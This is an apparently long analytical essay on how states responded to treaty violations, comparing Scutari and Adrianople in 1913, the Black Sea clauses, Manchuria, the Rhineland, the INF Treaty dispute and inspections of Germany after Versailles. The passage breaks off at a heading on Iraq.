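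The other powers now had their own reason to get Montenegro out of the city quickly. Grey confirmed to the Montenegrin government that an Austro-Hungarian invasion was imminent. Russia promised King Nikola money in return for the city, an idea that Italy's ambassador in London had already raised. The king gave in on 4 May. According to Hansard, Lord Morley, a cabinet minister, told the House of Lords the next day that the news removed a difficulty that had been very dangerous for the past five or six days. Hansard also records that a member of the Commons immediately asked whether Montenegro might hope for compensation.

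Montenegrin troops looted the city's merchants and burned the bazaar before they left. On 14 May about 1,000 sailors and marines from the five naval powers marched in, and a council of admirals took over the city's government. By June the garrison had grown to 1,644, the sum of the national contingents listed in the University of Central Arkansas' *Ottoman Empire/Albania (1905-1913)*. Austria-Hungary and Italy supplied 986 of them, and Russia again supplied none. Montenegro received a written guarantee, dated 29 August, of a loan of 30 million francs.

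### Adrianople: six powers that objected and did nothing

Bulgaria had captured Adrianople on 26 March 1913. The Ottoman government had taken power in a coup that January, mainly to keep the city, but in the Treaty of London of 30 May it had to cede everything in Europe west of a line from Enos on the Aegean to Midia on the Black Sea. Adrianople lay on the Bulgarian side.

The victors then fought over their gains. The Second Balkan War began on the night of 29–30 June, when Bulgarian troops attacked the Greeks and Serbs in Macedonia. Greece and Serbia drove them back, and Romania invaded from the north. Bulgaria had no army to spare for the south-east, and Ottoman troops crossed the frontier in July. According to Hansard, a British minister said on 21 July that until the last few days the Ottoman government had repeatedly denied that it intended to violate the frontier. On 22 July, 53 days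 after the treaty, troops under Enver Bey entered Adrianople without serious fighting. The Ottoman government had already appointed a civil governor.

On 21 July Noel Buxton, a Liberal member of Parliament, asked whether violating the Enos-Midia line was an insult to the powers like the one at Scutari, which they had "remedied by force in the case of Montenegro". The minister replied that Turkey and the Balkan states had made the treaty and the powers had only mediated. He could not say what action the powers might agree on. But The Spectator of 26 July still believed that the powers were determined not to let the Ottomans stay, and that further trouble would cost the empire some of its remaining European land. Anyone who estimated the chance of a joint response from statements like The Spectator's, or from what had just happened at Scutari, would have put it much too high.

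The main proposal was to give Russia a mandate to coerce the Ottomans. The New York Times' *Turkey's Advance Scares Powers* (1913), dated 23 July, reported that Russia was ready to act on Europe's behalf and that the British cabinet would discuss the idea that day. It predicted that Russia would occupy both sides of the Bosphorus in such an operation. Russia also threatened to seize Ottoman land in Asia and pressed France to stop lending to Constantinople. As late as 12 August, the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, told the Ottoman ambassador that "measures will be taken to compel you" to respect the treaty, according to a press cable published as *The Balkans*.

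None of this led to action, and the powers had different reasons for holding back.

- Austria-Hungary was unwilling to let Russia act against the Ottomans. Observers quoted by the New York Times had little doubt that, if Russia moved without its consent, it would occupy the Sanjak of Novi Pazar, a district between Serbia and Montenegro.
- Germany wanted Thrace, the region around Adrianople, to go back to the Ottomans so that it could regain its influence in Constantinople. This comes from the Russian minister in Sofia, in his memoir *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917*, and he was hardly a neutral witness.
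- Britain had no interest in Thrace for which it would fight. Newspapers in Calcutta also warned that coercing the Ottomans would cause unrest among India's Muslims. Grey rejected the idea that Britain had to protect Muslim states from the consequences of their own actions, but he offered no ships or troops.
- France and Italy had reasons to avoid a quarrel. French investors held much of the Ottoman debt, and Italy was waiting for the Ottomans to carry out an earlier treaty over Libya. How much either reason counted in this decision is uncertain.
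- Russia was the most willing, but it could expect an Austrian countermove, and it had come to fear that any change to the settlement would lead to others. Its minister in Sofia wrote that Russian protests became ["rarer and feebler day by day"](#) and then stopped.

The powers did protest jointly. They told the Ottoman government to respect the Enos-Midia line, but added that they would consider any change it regarded as indispensable for defending Constantinople. Grey repeated the offer in his August speech and also offered help with reform and finance. He warned that if the Ottomans refused, they would lose the powers' goodwill and might face financial distress or an armed intervention from which Britain could not protect them. But he said he was not making a threat, because Britain was not considering coercion of its own.

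In the same speech, Grey explained why the powers did not use force. Ships could not do the job, he said, so the powers would have had to land troops and march them "to shoot at the risk of being shot". Governments would rarely do that except in their own country's quarrel. He thought intervention was unlikely, either by the six powers together or by a single power with their mandate, although one power might intervene in its own interest if sufficiently provoked. An Ottoman minister who read the speech would have learned that joint force was improbable.

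The Ottoman government had much more at stake. Reuters reported on 19 August that the government's decision to keep Adrianople was unalterable and that its existence depended on the outcome. Turkish sources claimed that Enver had 400,000 troops, but they had every reason to exaggerate. At the end of September Bulgaria signed the Treaty of Constantinople, which confirmed Ottoman possession of the city.

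### The two cases on the five questions

| Question | Scutari | Adrianople |
|---|---|---|
| What had the parties promised? | The six powers had promised one another to uphold the award. Montenegro had promised nothing. | The Ottomans had signed the treaty. The powers had sponsored it but were not parties. |
| What did the violator do, and how fast? | It completed a six-month siege, 26 days after the powers told it to withdraw. | It occupied a city that Bulgaria could not defend, within days of crossing the line. |
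| Who could have reversed it, and at what cost? | Austria-Hungary, by invading a small neighbour and risking a clash with Serbia or Russia. | Russia, by attacking the Ottomans at the Bosphorus or in Asia and risking a clash with Austria-Hungary. |
| Where did the enforcers' interests diverge? | Russia and Italy disliked the remedy, but they disliked an Austro-Hungarian invasion more. | Austria-Hungary and probably Germany preferred an Ottoman Adrianople to a Russian intervention. |
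| What followed? | Montenegro withdrew and received the promise of a loan. | The Ottomans kept the city and Bulgaria accepted the loss by treaty. |

The promises that mattered were those the great powers had made to one another. Contrary to what a lawyer would expect, the Ottoman Empire kept its gain after breaking a treaty it had signed, while Montenegro had to leave after defying a decision it had never accepted. Grey described Britain's part in the naval demonstration as an "honourable obligation" arising from the agreement on Albania, but he recognised no such obligation over Adrianople. On 31 July he told the Commons that the Treaty of London still needed ratification, that he was not sure anyone had ratified it, and that he knew of no rule of international law to stop the Ottomans from denouncing it.

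The conduct of the other signatories weakened the treaty further. Grey said that every state involved in the war had disregarded treaties or alliances in the preceding weeks, and he thought it unfair to lead a "hue and cry" against one of them. Andrew Bonar Law, the leader of the opposition, thought it unreasonable to coerce the Ottomans for a breach when, he said, all the powers were neglecting their own obligations. Bulgaria was an awkward victim to defend, since it had started the war in which it lost the city.

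### Did joint force make the difference?

Montenegro had been under blockade for thirteen days when it took Scutari on 23 April, so joint naval force had failed to prevent the seizure. The simple explanation for the two outcomes, that the powers acted together over Scutari but not over Adrianople, is therefore incomplete. Hall credits the flotilla with forcing the Montenegrins out, and Kasmi credits diplomatic pressure and the blockade, but any account of the reversal has to explain what changed between 23 April and 4 May.

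Montenegro was a poor country with a short coast, and the powers could reach it by sea at little risk, which Grey said was not true of Thrace. Coercion probably could not have succeeded without this weakness. But the weakness cannot explain why Montenegro yielded when it did, because the country was just as weak throughout the five weeks in which it defied six great powers.

In those eleven days, Austria-Hungary prepared to invade and Russia offered money. Csaplár-Degovics links the king's surrender to both. His evidence comes from Vienna's archives and may exaggerate Vienna's part, but the sequence of events supports him. Since the threat and the offer came almost together, nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone. The promised 30 million francs were a loan, so they were worth less to Montenegro than the figure suggests. The money may have mattered mainly because it gave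 the king something to show for a retreat he could no longer avoid.

Hunger may have helped persuade Montenegro to leave Scutari. The troops who entered the city had hardly any food for themselves, and the king asked Vienna and Rome to send aid quickly so that he could hold it. The blockade could have contributed to this shortage, in which case it was more effective than its first two weeks suggest. But a winter of siege would have emptied the district of food even without a blockade, and Montenegrin troops kept the relief ships out until the king had agreed to withdraw.

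Austria-Hungary's readiness to act alone therefore looks like the most important difference, but Russia was also ready to act in July, or at least threatened to. The other powers responded to the two threats in opposite ways. In April an Austro-Hungarian invasion would have alarmed Russia and Italy, and the easiest way to avoid it was to get Montenegro out of Scutari. In July the other powers could avoid a Russian attack more easily by refusing Russia a mandate than by reversing the seizure, and Austria-Hungary could threaten to take territory if Russia attacked. Over Scutari, holding back in the hope that others would act had become dangerous, because it would have left Austria-Hungary to act alone.

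This also explains how the powers could adopt two different policies for the same reason. Grey told the Commons that each power followed its own interests and that all of them wanted to preserve the peace of Europe. In April, keeping peace among themselves required the powers to enforce their decision, but in July it was a reason to leave the Ottomans where they were.

The joint front also left Montenegro without a protector. Russia had accepted the award, Serbia had withdrawn its troops, and Italy offered sympathy but would not defend the siege. If Austria-Hungary had threatened Montenegro without the March agreement, Russia might have backed the king, and he might have held out. This is conjecture, but it fits the powers' efforts to keep Russia associated with a fleet in which it had no ships. The Ottomans faced no comparable front, and they could see that Russia's rivals did not want to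 help Russia.

The Ottoman army is a serious rival explanation. Even if Enver had only a fraction of the 400,000 men he was said to have, the powers could not have removed him with the few ships and small landing force that sufficed at Scutari. An enforcer does not have to attack the place that the violator has taken, though, as the Aosta Valley case showed. Russia could have put pressure on the Ottomans at the Bosphorus or on their Asian frontier, but the rivalry between the powers ruled this out, because those were the places where the others least wanted to see Russian troops.

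Bulgaria's isolation also mattered. Bulgaria could not try to retake Adrianople itself, because it was already losing to three other opponents. Albania had barely begun to exist as a state and was even less able to defend its claim to Scutari, but a great power regarded that city as its own concern. Hall describes Bulgaria as Russia's most important client in the region until 1913. By July that relationship was failing, and Russia was interested in Adrianople more to keep the Ottomans weak near the straits than to help Bulgaria. The injured party's own strength thus seems to have mattered less than whether a strong state would treat the seizure as its own concern.

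The two cases differ in at least five ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the outcomes. They are also not independent, because the Ottomans had watched the powers abandon their declaration of 1912 and then struggle for weeks to make Montenegro yield. Grey warned that hardly any case is an exact parallel to another. The two cases also provide no evidence of how often joint pressure works, or whether it could work [when the violator is itself a great power](#).

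The two cases can rule out some general claims. The "cardinal rule" that powers accept a fait accompli failed within eleven days of being stated in the Commons. A unanimous demand does not reliably lead to action, because the powers made one in each case and enforced only one. A violator's signature on a treaty does not by itself make enforcement more likely.

Both outcomes had consequences beyond the two cities. Bulgaria, defeated and without effective help from Russia, turned to Germany and Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary clashed with Serbia over Albania again in October 1913, and Hall argues that these disputes influenced its decision to fight Serbia in 1914. Austrian leaders may have learned from the Scutari crisis that a few days of mobilisation achieved more than months of conference diplomacy, although Hall does not make this claim.

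## What happened when the violator was itself a great power?

The powers could make Montenegro leave Scutari because Montenegro was small and poor. When a great power breaks an agreement, the others can usually reverse the result only by risking a major war. In *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, Hathaway and Patrick (2025) write that smaller states face meaningful limits on their use of force, while major powers have considerable freedom to use it.

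In four cases between 1870 and 2019, the violator kept what it had taken or built, at least until a later war, but the other parties' responses varied. In 1871 they accepted Russia's repudiation of limits on its Black Sea navy and made the change legal. They condemned Japan in 1933 and Germany in 1936 but did not act on the condemnations. In 2019 the United States responded to Russia's building a banned missile by leaving the treaty that prohibited it.

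### The Black Sea clauses, 1870–71

The Treaty of Paris ended the Crimean War on 30 March 1856. It closed the Black Sea to warships, apart from a few light vessels, and barred Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping naval arsenals on its shores. Two weeks later, Britain, France and Austria signed a second treaty guaranteeing the Ottoman Empire "jointly and severally". That treaty made any breach of the Paris terms a *casus belli*, or cause for war, according to the text Lord Derby read to the House of Lords in 1876 (Hansard). None of the other three cases was backed by such a strong promise.

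Russia waited until one of the guarantors could not fight. On 2 September 1870 Prussia captured the French emperor at Sedan. A week later a senior Russian official told the Prussian minister in St Petersburg that Russia did not need a congress to get rid of the clauses. He said Russia would declare that they had lapsed and, with open Prussian support, could expect only "platonic" protests from Britain. *The End of the Crimean System* (1961) cites this conversation from the Prussian minister's dispatch.

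On 31 October the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, signed a circular telling the powers that the tsar could no longer consider himself bound by terms that limited his sovereign rights in the Black Sea (Presidential Library, *Russia initiated the repeal of the Black Sea neutralization*). According to the translation in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856*, he objected that Russia had disarmed in the Black Sea while the Ottomans could keep any number of warships in the adjoining straits, which were closed to foreign navies only in peacetime. He also complained that the powers had let others alter the 1856 settlement, chiefly in the Danubian Principalities, the future Romania.

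Russia's violation was only a declaration, so the other powers had no ships or forts to remove. Russia described it as abrogating a theoretical principle "without immediate application", and its ambassador in Constantinople said that the tsar did not intend to build a fleet at present (Hansard). To reverse the violation, the other powers had to make Russia retract the declaration, but Gorchakov told the British ambassador that the decision was irrevocable. He added that Britain would never have made concessions in response to a diplomatic request, but was too prudent to reject a fait accompli.

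The guarantors were in no position to prove him wrong. German armies were besieging Paris. Austria-Hungary protested sharply, but it had proposed revising the clauses in 1867. The Ottoman government, which the clauses were meant to protect, did not want a war and later thanked Britain for not insisting on a retraction. Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, thought Russia's method clumsy, but had little interest in the treaty and credited the tsar with restraining Austria-Hungary during the war with France. In London, Foreign Secretary Lord Granville passed on to Prime Minister William Gladstone a warning that Dover Castle could not resist a single ironclad warship.

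Granville's reply of 10 November objected to Russia's method and left room for discussing the substance. On 21 November Odo Russell, a British envoy at Bismarck's headquarters in Versailles, told Bismarck that the question in its present state would compel Britain to fight Russia, with or without allies. Nobody had approved this threat, but it led Bismarck to propose a conference. Gladstone told the Commons the following February that the government had not instructed Russell to say this (Hansard), and he had already written privately that the claim had no foundation. Granville still thought it had been useful. He feared that "our whole success" came from the belief that Britain would go to war.

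The conference opened in London on 17 January 1871. Its members first signed a protocol declaring that no power can free itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the consent of the others. On 13 March, 133 days after the circular, they signed a treaty that abolished the Black Sea clauses. In exchange, the treaty allowed the sultan to open the straits to friendly warships in peacetime if he needed them to uphold the rest of the Paris treaty (Hansard).

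Russia signed both documents readily. A British MP who had been in St Petersburg in December quoted a Russian Foreign Office newspaper inviting Europe to clothe Russia's demands "in a legal dress". He also reported that the published British papers contained 25 assurances that the conference would meet without a "foregone conclusion", although every diplomat knew what it would conclude. Britain had hoped for a stronger safeguard, with Prussia joining the guarantee of 1856. Bismarck answered that the German parliament would never ratify a promise to fight for other nations.

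### Manchuria, 1931–33

Japan had bound itself by three agreements. It had joined the League of Nations, whose Covenant required members to respect each other's territory and, under Article 16, to cut off trade with any state that went to war in disregard of the Covenant's procedures. It had also promised to respect China's integrity in the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, though that treaty required signatories only to communicate "fully and frankly" about problems. Finally, it had renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928.

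On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, which guarded Japan's railway in Manchuria, set off an explosion on the line near Mukden (now Shenyang) and blamed Chinese soldiers. The army had little more than 10,000 men. Chinese forces in the region were several times larger, but their commander had ordered them not to resist, and Mukden fell by the next day.

The cabinet in Tokyo had not approved the attack, which made it harder to choose a response. The cabinet promised to withdraw the troops once Japanese lives and property were safe, but the army kept advancing, and the League's procedure fell further behind events. Foreign governments hoped that the civilian ministers would regain control, and feared that pressure on Japan would discredit them.

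| Date | In Manchuria | At the League |
|---|---|---|
| September 1931 | Japan takes Mukden | China appeals on the 21st |
| October 1931 | Japanese troops keep advancing | Council members vote 13 to 1 for withdrawal by 16 November |
| December 1931 | Japan prepares to take Jinzhou, the last Chinese administrative centre | Council agrees to a commission of inquiry, which Japan had proposed |
| February 1932 | Japan takes Harbin, in the north | The commission reaches Tokyo on the 29th |
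| March 1932 | Local allies of the army proclaim the state of Manchukuo on the 1st | The commission has not yet visited Manchuria |
| September 1932 | Japan recognises Manchukuo on the 15th | The commission has just signed its report |
| February 1933 | Japan invades the neighbouring province of Jehol | The Assembly adopts its verdict on the 24th |

The October vote had no legal force, because the Council needed unanimity and Japan cast the only vote against. Japan then proposed an inquiry, which gave the Council something to agree on that did not involve withdrawal.

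Britain's Lord Lytton led the commission, whose other members came from France, Germany, Italy and the United States. They found that Japan's operations on the night of 18 September were not legitimate self-defence and that Manchukuo did not come from a genuine independence movement. But they advised against simply restoring the situation of early September 1931, because they expected the same troubles to recur. They proposed an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with a special police force in place of both armies. The Assembly adopted a report based on their findings by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. The Japanese delegation walked out, and on 27 March Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

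The League of Nations gave its verdict 525 days after Japan's attack, when Manchukuo had existed for nearly a year. The delay mattered less than it seems, because governments knew within days whose troops were in Mukden. Those that could have acted lacked the will, and a long inquiry suited them.

The United States could put the most pressure on Japan because it bought most of Japan's silk exports, but it did not belong to the League, and President Hoover believed that economic sanctions would lead to war. His secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise changes made in breach of its treaties. Britain had an unfinished naval base at Singapore and had abandoned the gold standard on the day China appealed. Its only material measure was an arms embargo on both China and Japan, which it imposed in February 1933 and dropped after two weeks.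 The Soviet Union, the only great power with a land border in the region, stayed neutral and sold its Manchurian railway to Manchukuo in 1935. Smaller League members called for firmness but had no fleets to send.

Japan held Manchuria until the Soviet army invaded in August 1945. Governments negotiating over arms in 1936 already expected a dangerous future, and Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, lists the League's failure against Japan, and later against Italy in Africa, among the reasons.

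### The Rhineland, March 1936

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 under threat of invasion, barred it from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of the river's eastern bank. Germany freely confirmed this demilitarised zone at Locarno in 1925, in a treaty with France and Belgium that Britain and Italy guaranteed.

The guarantee was less automatic than it looked. After a flagrant breach, each guarantor had to help the injured party immediately, but only once it had decided for itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that the assembly of troops in the zone made immediate action necessary. A guarantor that preferred to wait could argue that German soldiers entering German towns did not meet this test.

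German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936. Estimates of the regular troops range from about 20,000 to 30,000, not counting the armed police already there, and only three battalions went on to the towns near the western frontier. Germany was already rearming in breach of Versailles, but its army was still far from ready for a major war. Hitler justified the move by claiming that France's pact with the Soviet Union was incompatible with Locarno. The same day he offered France and Belgium 25-year non-aggression pacts and a new demilitarised zone on both sides of the frontier, and said that Germany might return to the League. Fearon's reasoning suggests that a replacement deal of this kind can tempt the injured parties.

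France had expected the move but had no plan for a limited response. A caretaker government was in office, with elections seven weeks away and the franc under pressure. The army was organised for a long defensive war, and its commanders told ministers that it could not advance without a large mobilisation. They also estimated that Germany had nearly 300,000 men in the zone, roughly ten times the regular force French troops would have met, because they counted police, labour service and party formations.

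British ministers had never valued the zone as highly. In February the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had suggested to the cabinet that Britain and France negotiate its surrender while they could still get something in return. After 7 March the government regretted losing a bargaining chip more than it regretted the arrival of the troops, and people commonly remarked that the Germans were only going into their own back garden. Italy, the other guarantor, was under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia and did not want to help the governments that had voted for them. On 19 March the League Council, meeting in London, found that Germany had broken its obligations. Britain agreed to hold military staff talks with France and Belgium, but the German troops stayed in the zone.

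Historians still disagree about whether force would have worked. Winston Churchill claimed in his memoirs that French mobilisation would have compelled Germany to retreat and might have brought Hitler down. His supporters can cite Hitler's interpreter, who recalled him saying that the 48 hours after the march into the Rhineland were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that German troops would have had to withdraw if the French had moved. But the historian Donald Cameron Watt, working from German military orders, argued in 1966 that the army meant to fight after falling back from its most exposed positions. Stephen Schuker went further in 1986, arguing that France had missed no opportunity because it had neither the money nor the intention to act, and its leaders had largely given up on the zone beforehand.

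Much of this dispute is over separate questions. France probably could have defeated the troops in the zone, and Schuker's argument that it was never going to try does not contradict this. What would have happened afterwards is much less certain. The 1923 occupation of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, had left France poorer and isolated from Britain. A second occupation would have needed an aim, an end date and enough allies to share its cost, and nobody had worked these out. Still, a later response was bound to be harder, because once Germany could fortify its western border, France could no longer easily threaten it on behalf of Czechoslovakia or Poland.

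### The 9M729 missile, 2014–19

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991 and inspected each other's sites. Those inspections ended in 2001. According to the American withdrawal statement, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), Russia was working on a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s at the latest.

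The United States made its accusation public in July 2014. Russia denied it and, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline (NTI, 2019), made its own accusation the same month. Russia said the MK-41 launchers that the United States was preparing to install in Romania for missile defence could also fire cruise missiles.

The dispute over the 9M729 was about its range, which observers cannot determine from a missile's appearance. Russia eventually acknowledged that the missile existed but put its range at 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. American officials said that Russia had tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and at shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible, and only the two together showed a violation. Washington kept most of its evidence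 secret, so outsiders could not check this account. In December 2018 the U.S. State Department (2018) complained that Russia still refused to answer key questions about the missile, while the United States had explained its own launchers in detail. That month the NATO allies, some of which had been doubtful for years, endorsed the American finding.

The US response to Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty escalated slowly. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, says the Pentagon began studying military options in 2014 and Washington announced a combination of diplomatic, military and economic measures in December 2017. President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. His secretary of state,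 Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to comply only in December, after that announcement. Talks in Geneva failed in January 2019, both countries suspended their obligations in early February, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

The US threat to leave the INF Treaty had a weakness as a way to make Russia comply. *U.S. Suspends Compliance With INF Treaty, Gives Russia 6 Months* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Pompeo said the United States would reconsider if Russia complied. But Trump had already announced the withdrawal, and he had also cited China, which was not bound by the treaty and could build the missiles that the United States could not. Russia could do nothing about this second reason. If Russian officials concluded that Washington wanted to leave anyway, they had no reason to give up their missile to keep the treaty alive. It is doubtful that a firmer assurance would have persuaded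 them, since they had refused for more than four years.

Russia kept the 9M729 and had deployed it in several battalions by the time the treaty ended. Dahlgren (2019) notes in *United States Withdraws from INF Treaty* that the Kremlin still denied breaking the rules. The United States was now free to match the missile but had little to deploy. Congress had approved $48 million for research on such missiles for 2019, and the Pentagon had asked for nearly $100 million more, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*. On the day of withdrawal, the U.S. Department of Defense (2019) stressed that its research had stayed within the treaty and described the programmes as being at an early stage. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using an MK-41 launcher of the kind Russia had complained about. Bugos (2019) pointed out in *U.S.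 Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* that New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear deployments. New START expired in February 2026.

### What the three responses achieved

| Case | Time from act to formal response | Who might have forced a reversal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea, 1870 | 133 days | Britain and Austria-Hungary, by war, without France | Acceptance with a legal formula |
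| Manchuria, 1931 | 525 days | The United States and Britain, by trade sanctions or at sea | Condemnation without action |
| Rhineland, 1936 | 12 days | France, by invading the zone | Condemnation without action |
| 9M729, 2014 | Five years from the public accusation | Nobody, short of attacking Russia | Reciprocal withdrawal |

The League Council judged Germany more than forty times as fast as the Assembly had judged Japan, with the same practical effect.

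The formula of 1871 had some effect, though not much. In 1878, after defeating the Ottomans, Russia imposed a peace that again rewrote the settlement of 1856. Britain cited the protocol of 1871 to insist that the other powers had to consent, and Russia submitted its gains to a congress in Berlin and gave up a good part of them. Britain had also sent warships towards Constantinople by then, and Austria-Hungary was hostile, so the principle probably gave Russia a respectable way to yield to force. The guarantee of April 1856 had even less effect. A member of the Commons said in 1880 that the treaties of 1856 "had never been operative" (Hansard).

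Condemnation by the League of Nations kept China's legal claim to Manchuria alive. Most governments never recognised Manchukuo, so China had no rival title to contest when Japan lost the war in 1945. But China had to wait twelve years to benefit, and the Assembly's vote did nothing to shorten the wait. Japan also left the League in response to the vote, which ended the League's remaining influence in Tokyo.

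Withdrawal frees the injured party to restore the military balance, as Iklé described. This suits an agreement whose main purpose is to keep two rivals level. But if the agreement exists to prevent a danger to both, the injured party adds to that danger when it stops complying.

A numerical example, again illustrative, shows the difficulty. Two states agree not to build a technology. If only one state has it, that state gains 20 and the other loses 20. The technology could also cause a disaster in which each state would lose 1,000. The risk of disaster is 1% if one state builds it and 4% if both do, because they then race each other.

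| Situation | Violator | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 0 | 0 |
| Only the violator builds | 20 − 10 = +10 | −20 − 10 = −30 |
| Both build | −40 | −40 |

The threat to withdraw would deter the violator if it believed the threat, because it would fall from +10 to −40. But once the violation has happened, the other state loses a further 10 by carrying the threat out. The violator can guess this and go ahead. If having the technology alone is worth 40 instead of 20, the other state stands at −50 after the violation and improves to −40 by building too. The threat is then believable, but a violator that goes ahead regardless leaves both states facing the 4% risk. In general, the injured state gains from withdrawing only when

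cost of being left behind > extra danger to itself if both build.

The INF Treaty kept the two arsenals level and removed missiles that could have reached European capitals within minutes, leaving governments almost no time to recognise a false alarm. Washington made the decision to withdraw, although Europeans faced most of that danger. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its declared moratorium on deploying such missiles, citing American deployments. It might have done both even if the United States had stayed in the treaty, since it had violated the treaty while it was in force.

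The United States could have stayed in the treaty and answered the 9M729 with missiles launched from ships or aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. Russia would then have remained the only party in breach. The defenders of withdrawal still had a serious case, because a treaty that only one side observes limits only that side, and continuing to honour it suggests to other governments that they can cheat without consequence. Leaving gave the United States the option of land-based missiles in Asia, but it also meant that Russia no longer had to hide or deny anything.

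### Was acceptance sometimes the better choice?

The Black Sea clauses are the best candidate for a term that could never have been maintained. They permanently forbade Russia, a great power, to defend its own coast there with warships, and its opponents could impose them only because it had lost the Crimean War. Lord Russell, who had negotiated for Britain in 1855, wrote to Granville that he had always thought the restriction "too degrading". Gladstone told Parliament that he had considered it impossible to maintain from the start. Disraeli replied that Britain and its allies had fought for another year to obtain this term, after Russia had conceded nearly everything else (Hansard). Gladstone was also overstating his earlier doubts, since in 1856 he had warned that neutralisation would prove a "series of pitfalls" in wartime but had not quite predicted that it would collapse.

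Later events suggest that Gladstone's policy was better than its reputation. Russia was slow to use its new right to keep a Black Sea fleet. When it fought the Ottomans in 1877–78, Ottoman ironclads still commanded the sea. Russian yards were not building ironclads to challenge the strongest British ships until around 1885, when they had three under construction, according to Papers Past's *Russia's Naval Strength in the Black Sea*. Russia won the war on land, where the clauses would not have protected the Ottomans. To keep the clauses, Britain would have had to fight in 1870 with its main ally defeated, and perhaps again each time Russia recovered.

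That defence does not answer the question Lord Cairns asked in the Lords in February 1871, which was whether Britain had really meant to risk war over a matter of form if it agreed with Russia on the substance. The Spectator reported his surprise. The answer depends on how much other treaties rely on the form. Britain was party to many that it wanted to keep, including the guarantee of Belgium, and a rule that any signatory may leave when convenient would have weakened all of them.

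The same defence is weaker for the other cases. Accepting a violation works only if the violator's aims stop at the term it has repudiated. Russia wanted its coast back and waited years before building much of a fleet, whereas Germany used the Rhineland to protect itself while it moved against its neighbours. Many people in Britain thought in March 1936 that Germany could not be kept out of its own territory for ever, and they may have been right. The powers could not be sure then that Germany would go further, but Hitler had already broken enough undertakings to give them little reason to trust his offer of new ones.

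China bore the loss of Manchuria and never agreed to it, whereas in 1871 the Ottomans had preferred a conference to a war. The Lytton commission's view that the old situation was unworkable therefore supported a new arrangement with China's consent, but did not justify leaving Japan in control of Manchuria. Russia's case over the 9M729 is the weakest, because the INF Treaty let either party leave on six months' notice. In 2007 Russia had threatened to leave over American missile defences, but it then stayed in the treaty and kept the missile.

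A state that finds its obligations intolerable can also ask the others to change them. In April 1936, a month after German troops entered the Rhineland, Turkey asked for permission to fortify the straits beside Istanbul, which a 1923 treaty had demilitarised. The parties met at Montreux in Switzerland and agreed by 20 July. The German example gave Turkey some of its bargaining power, since everyone could see that it might fortify the straits anyway if they refused. Lippert lists the Montreux Convention as still in force, while the naval limitation treaties of the same decade have all lapsed.

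## Have banned weapons programmes been reversed after discovery?

Of Germany, Iraq, North Korea and Iran, only Iraq gave up its banned weapons, and it did so after losing a war. Germany rearmed, North Korea tested a bomb, and international inspectors can no longer say where Iran keeps its most dangerous uranium. The other parties had years of warning in all four cases. A banned weapons programme usually takes years to produce a weapon, which should give them more time to respond than they had when German troops entered the Rhineland in a day.

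### Germany: seven years of inspection, then a separate deal

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. An Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, staffed by officers of the victorious powers, began work in January 1920 and supervised the destruction of more than 30,000 guns and millions of rifles. When Germany delayed, the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr. In an ultimatum in May 1921, they gave the German government six days to accept terms on disarmament and reparations, and it accepted.

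In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, and German officials stopped working with the Allied inspectors. A general inspection could not begin until September 1924. The inspectors found that Germany was training more men than the Treaty of Versailles allowed, running a general staff under another name and keeping machinery for making arms. In response, the Allies kept their troops in Cologne past January 1925, when they had been due to leave.

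This pressure ended once the Locarno agreements had led the Allies to value good relations with Germany more than correcting its remaining violations. Allied troops left Cologne. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that the German army was working secretly with the Soviet Union. Nine days later the Allies agreed to end the commission, which closed on 31 January 1927.

By then Germany had moved its most sensitive work abroad. It trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union and later ran a tank school near Kazan, while a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines. The inspectors had destroyed a lot of equipment, but German officers and engineers kept their skills and continued to use them.

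In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force, and on the 16th it introduced conscription for an army of about half a million men. Britain, France and Italy protested together at Stresa in April, and the League Council condemned the breach. On 15 June Germany launched its first new submarine, which the Treaty of Versailles banned. Three days later Britain signed a separate naval agreement with Germany without consulting France or Italy. It allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage, and up to 45% in submarines.

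The Admiralty had a reasonable case for the naval agreement with Germany. Germany was going to build ships regardless of the Versailles treaty, nobody was preparing to stop it, and a ceiling on the German fleet would free more British ships to face Japan. But France was also a party to the Versailles limits, and Britain had endorsed their breach in return for a benefit to itself. Hitler renounced the naval agreement in April 1939.

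### Iraq: disarmament that nobody could confirm

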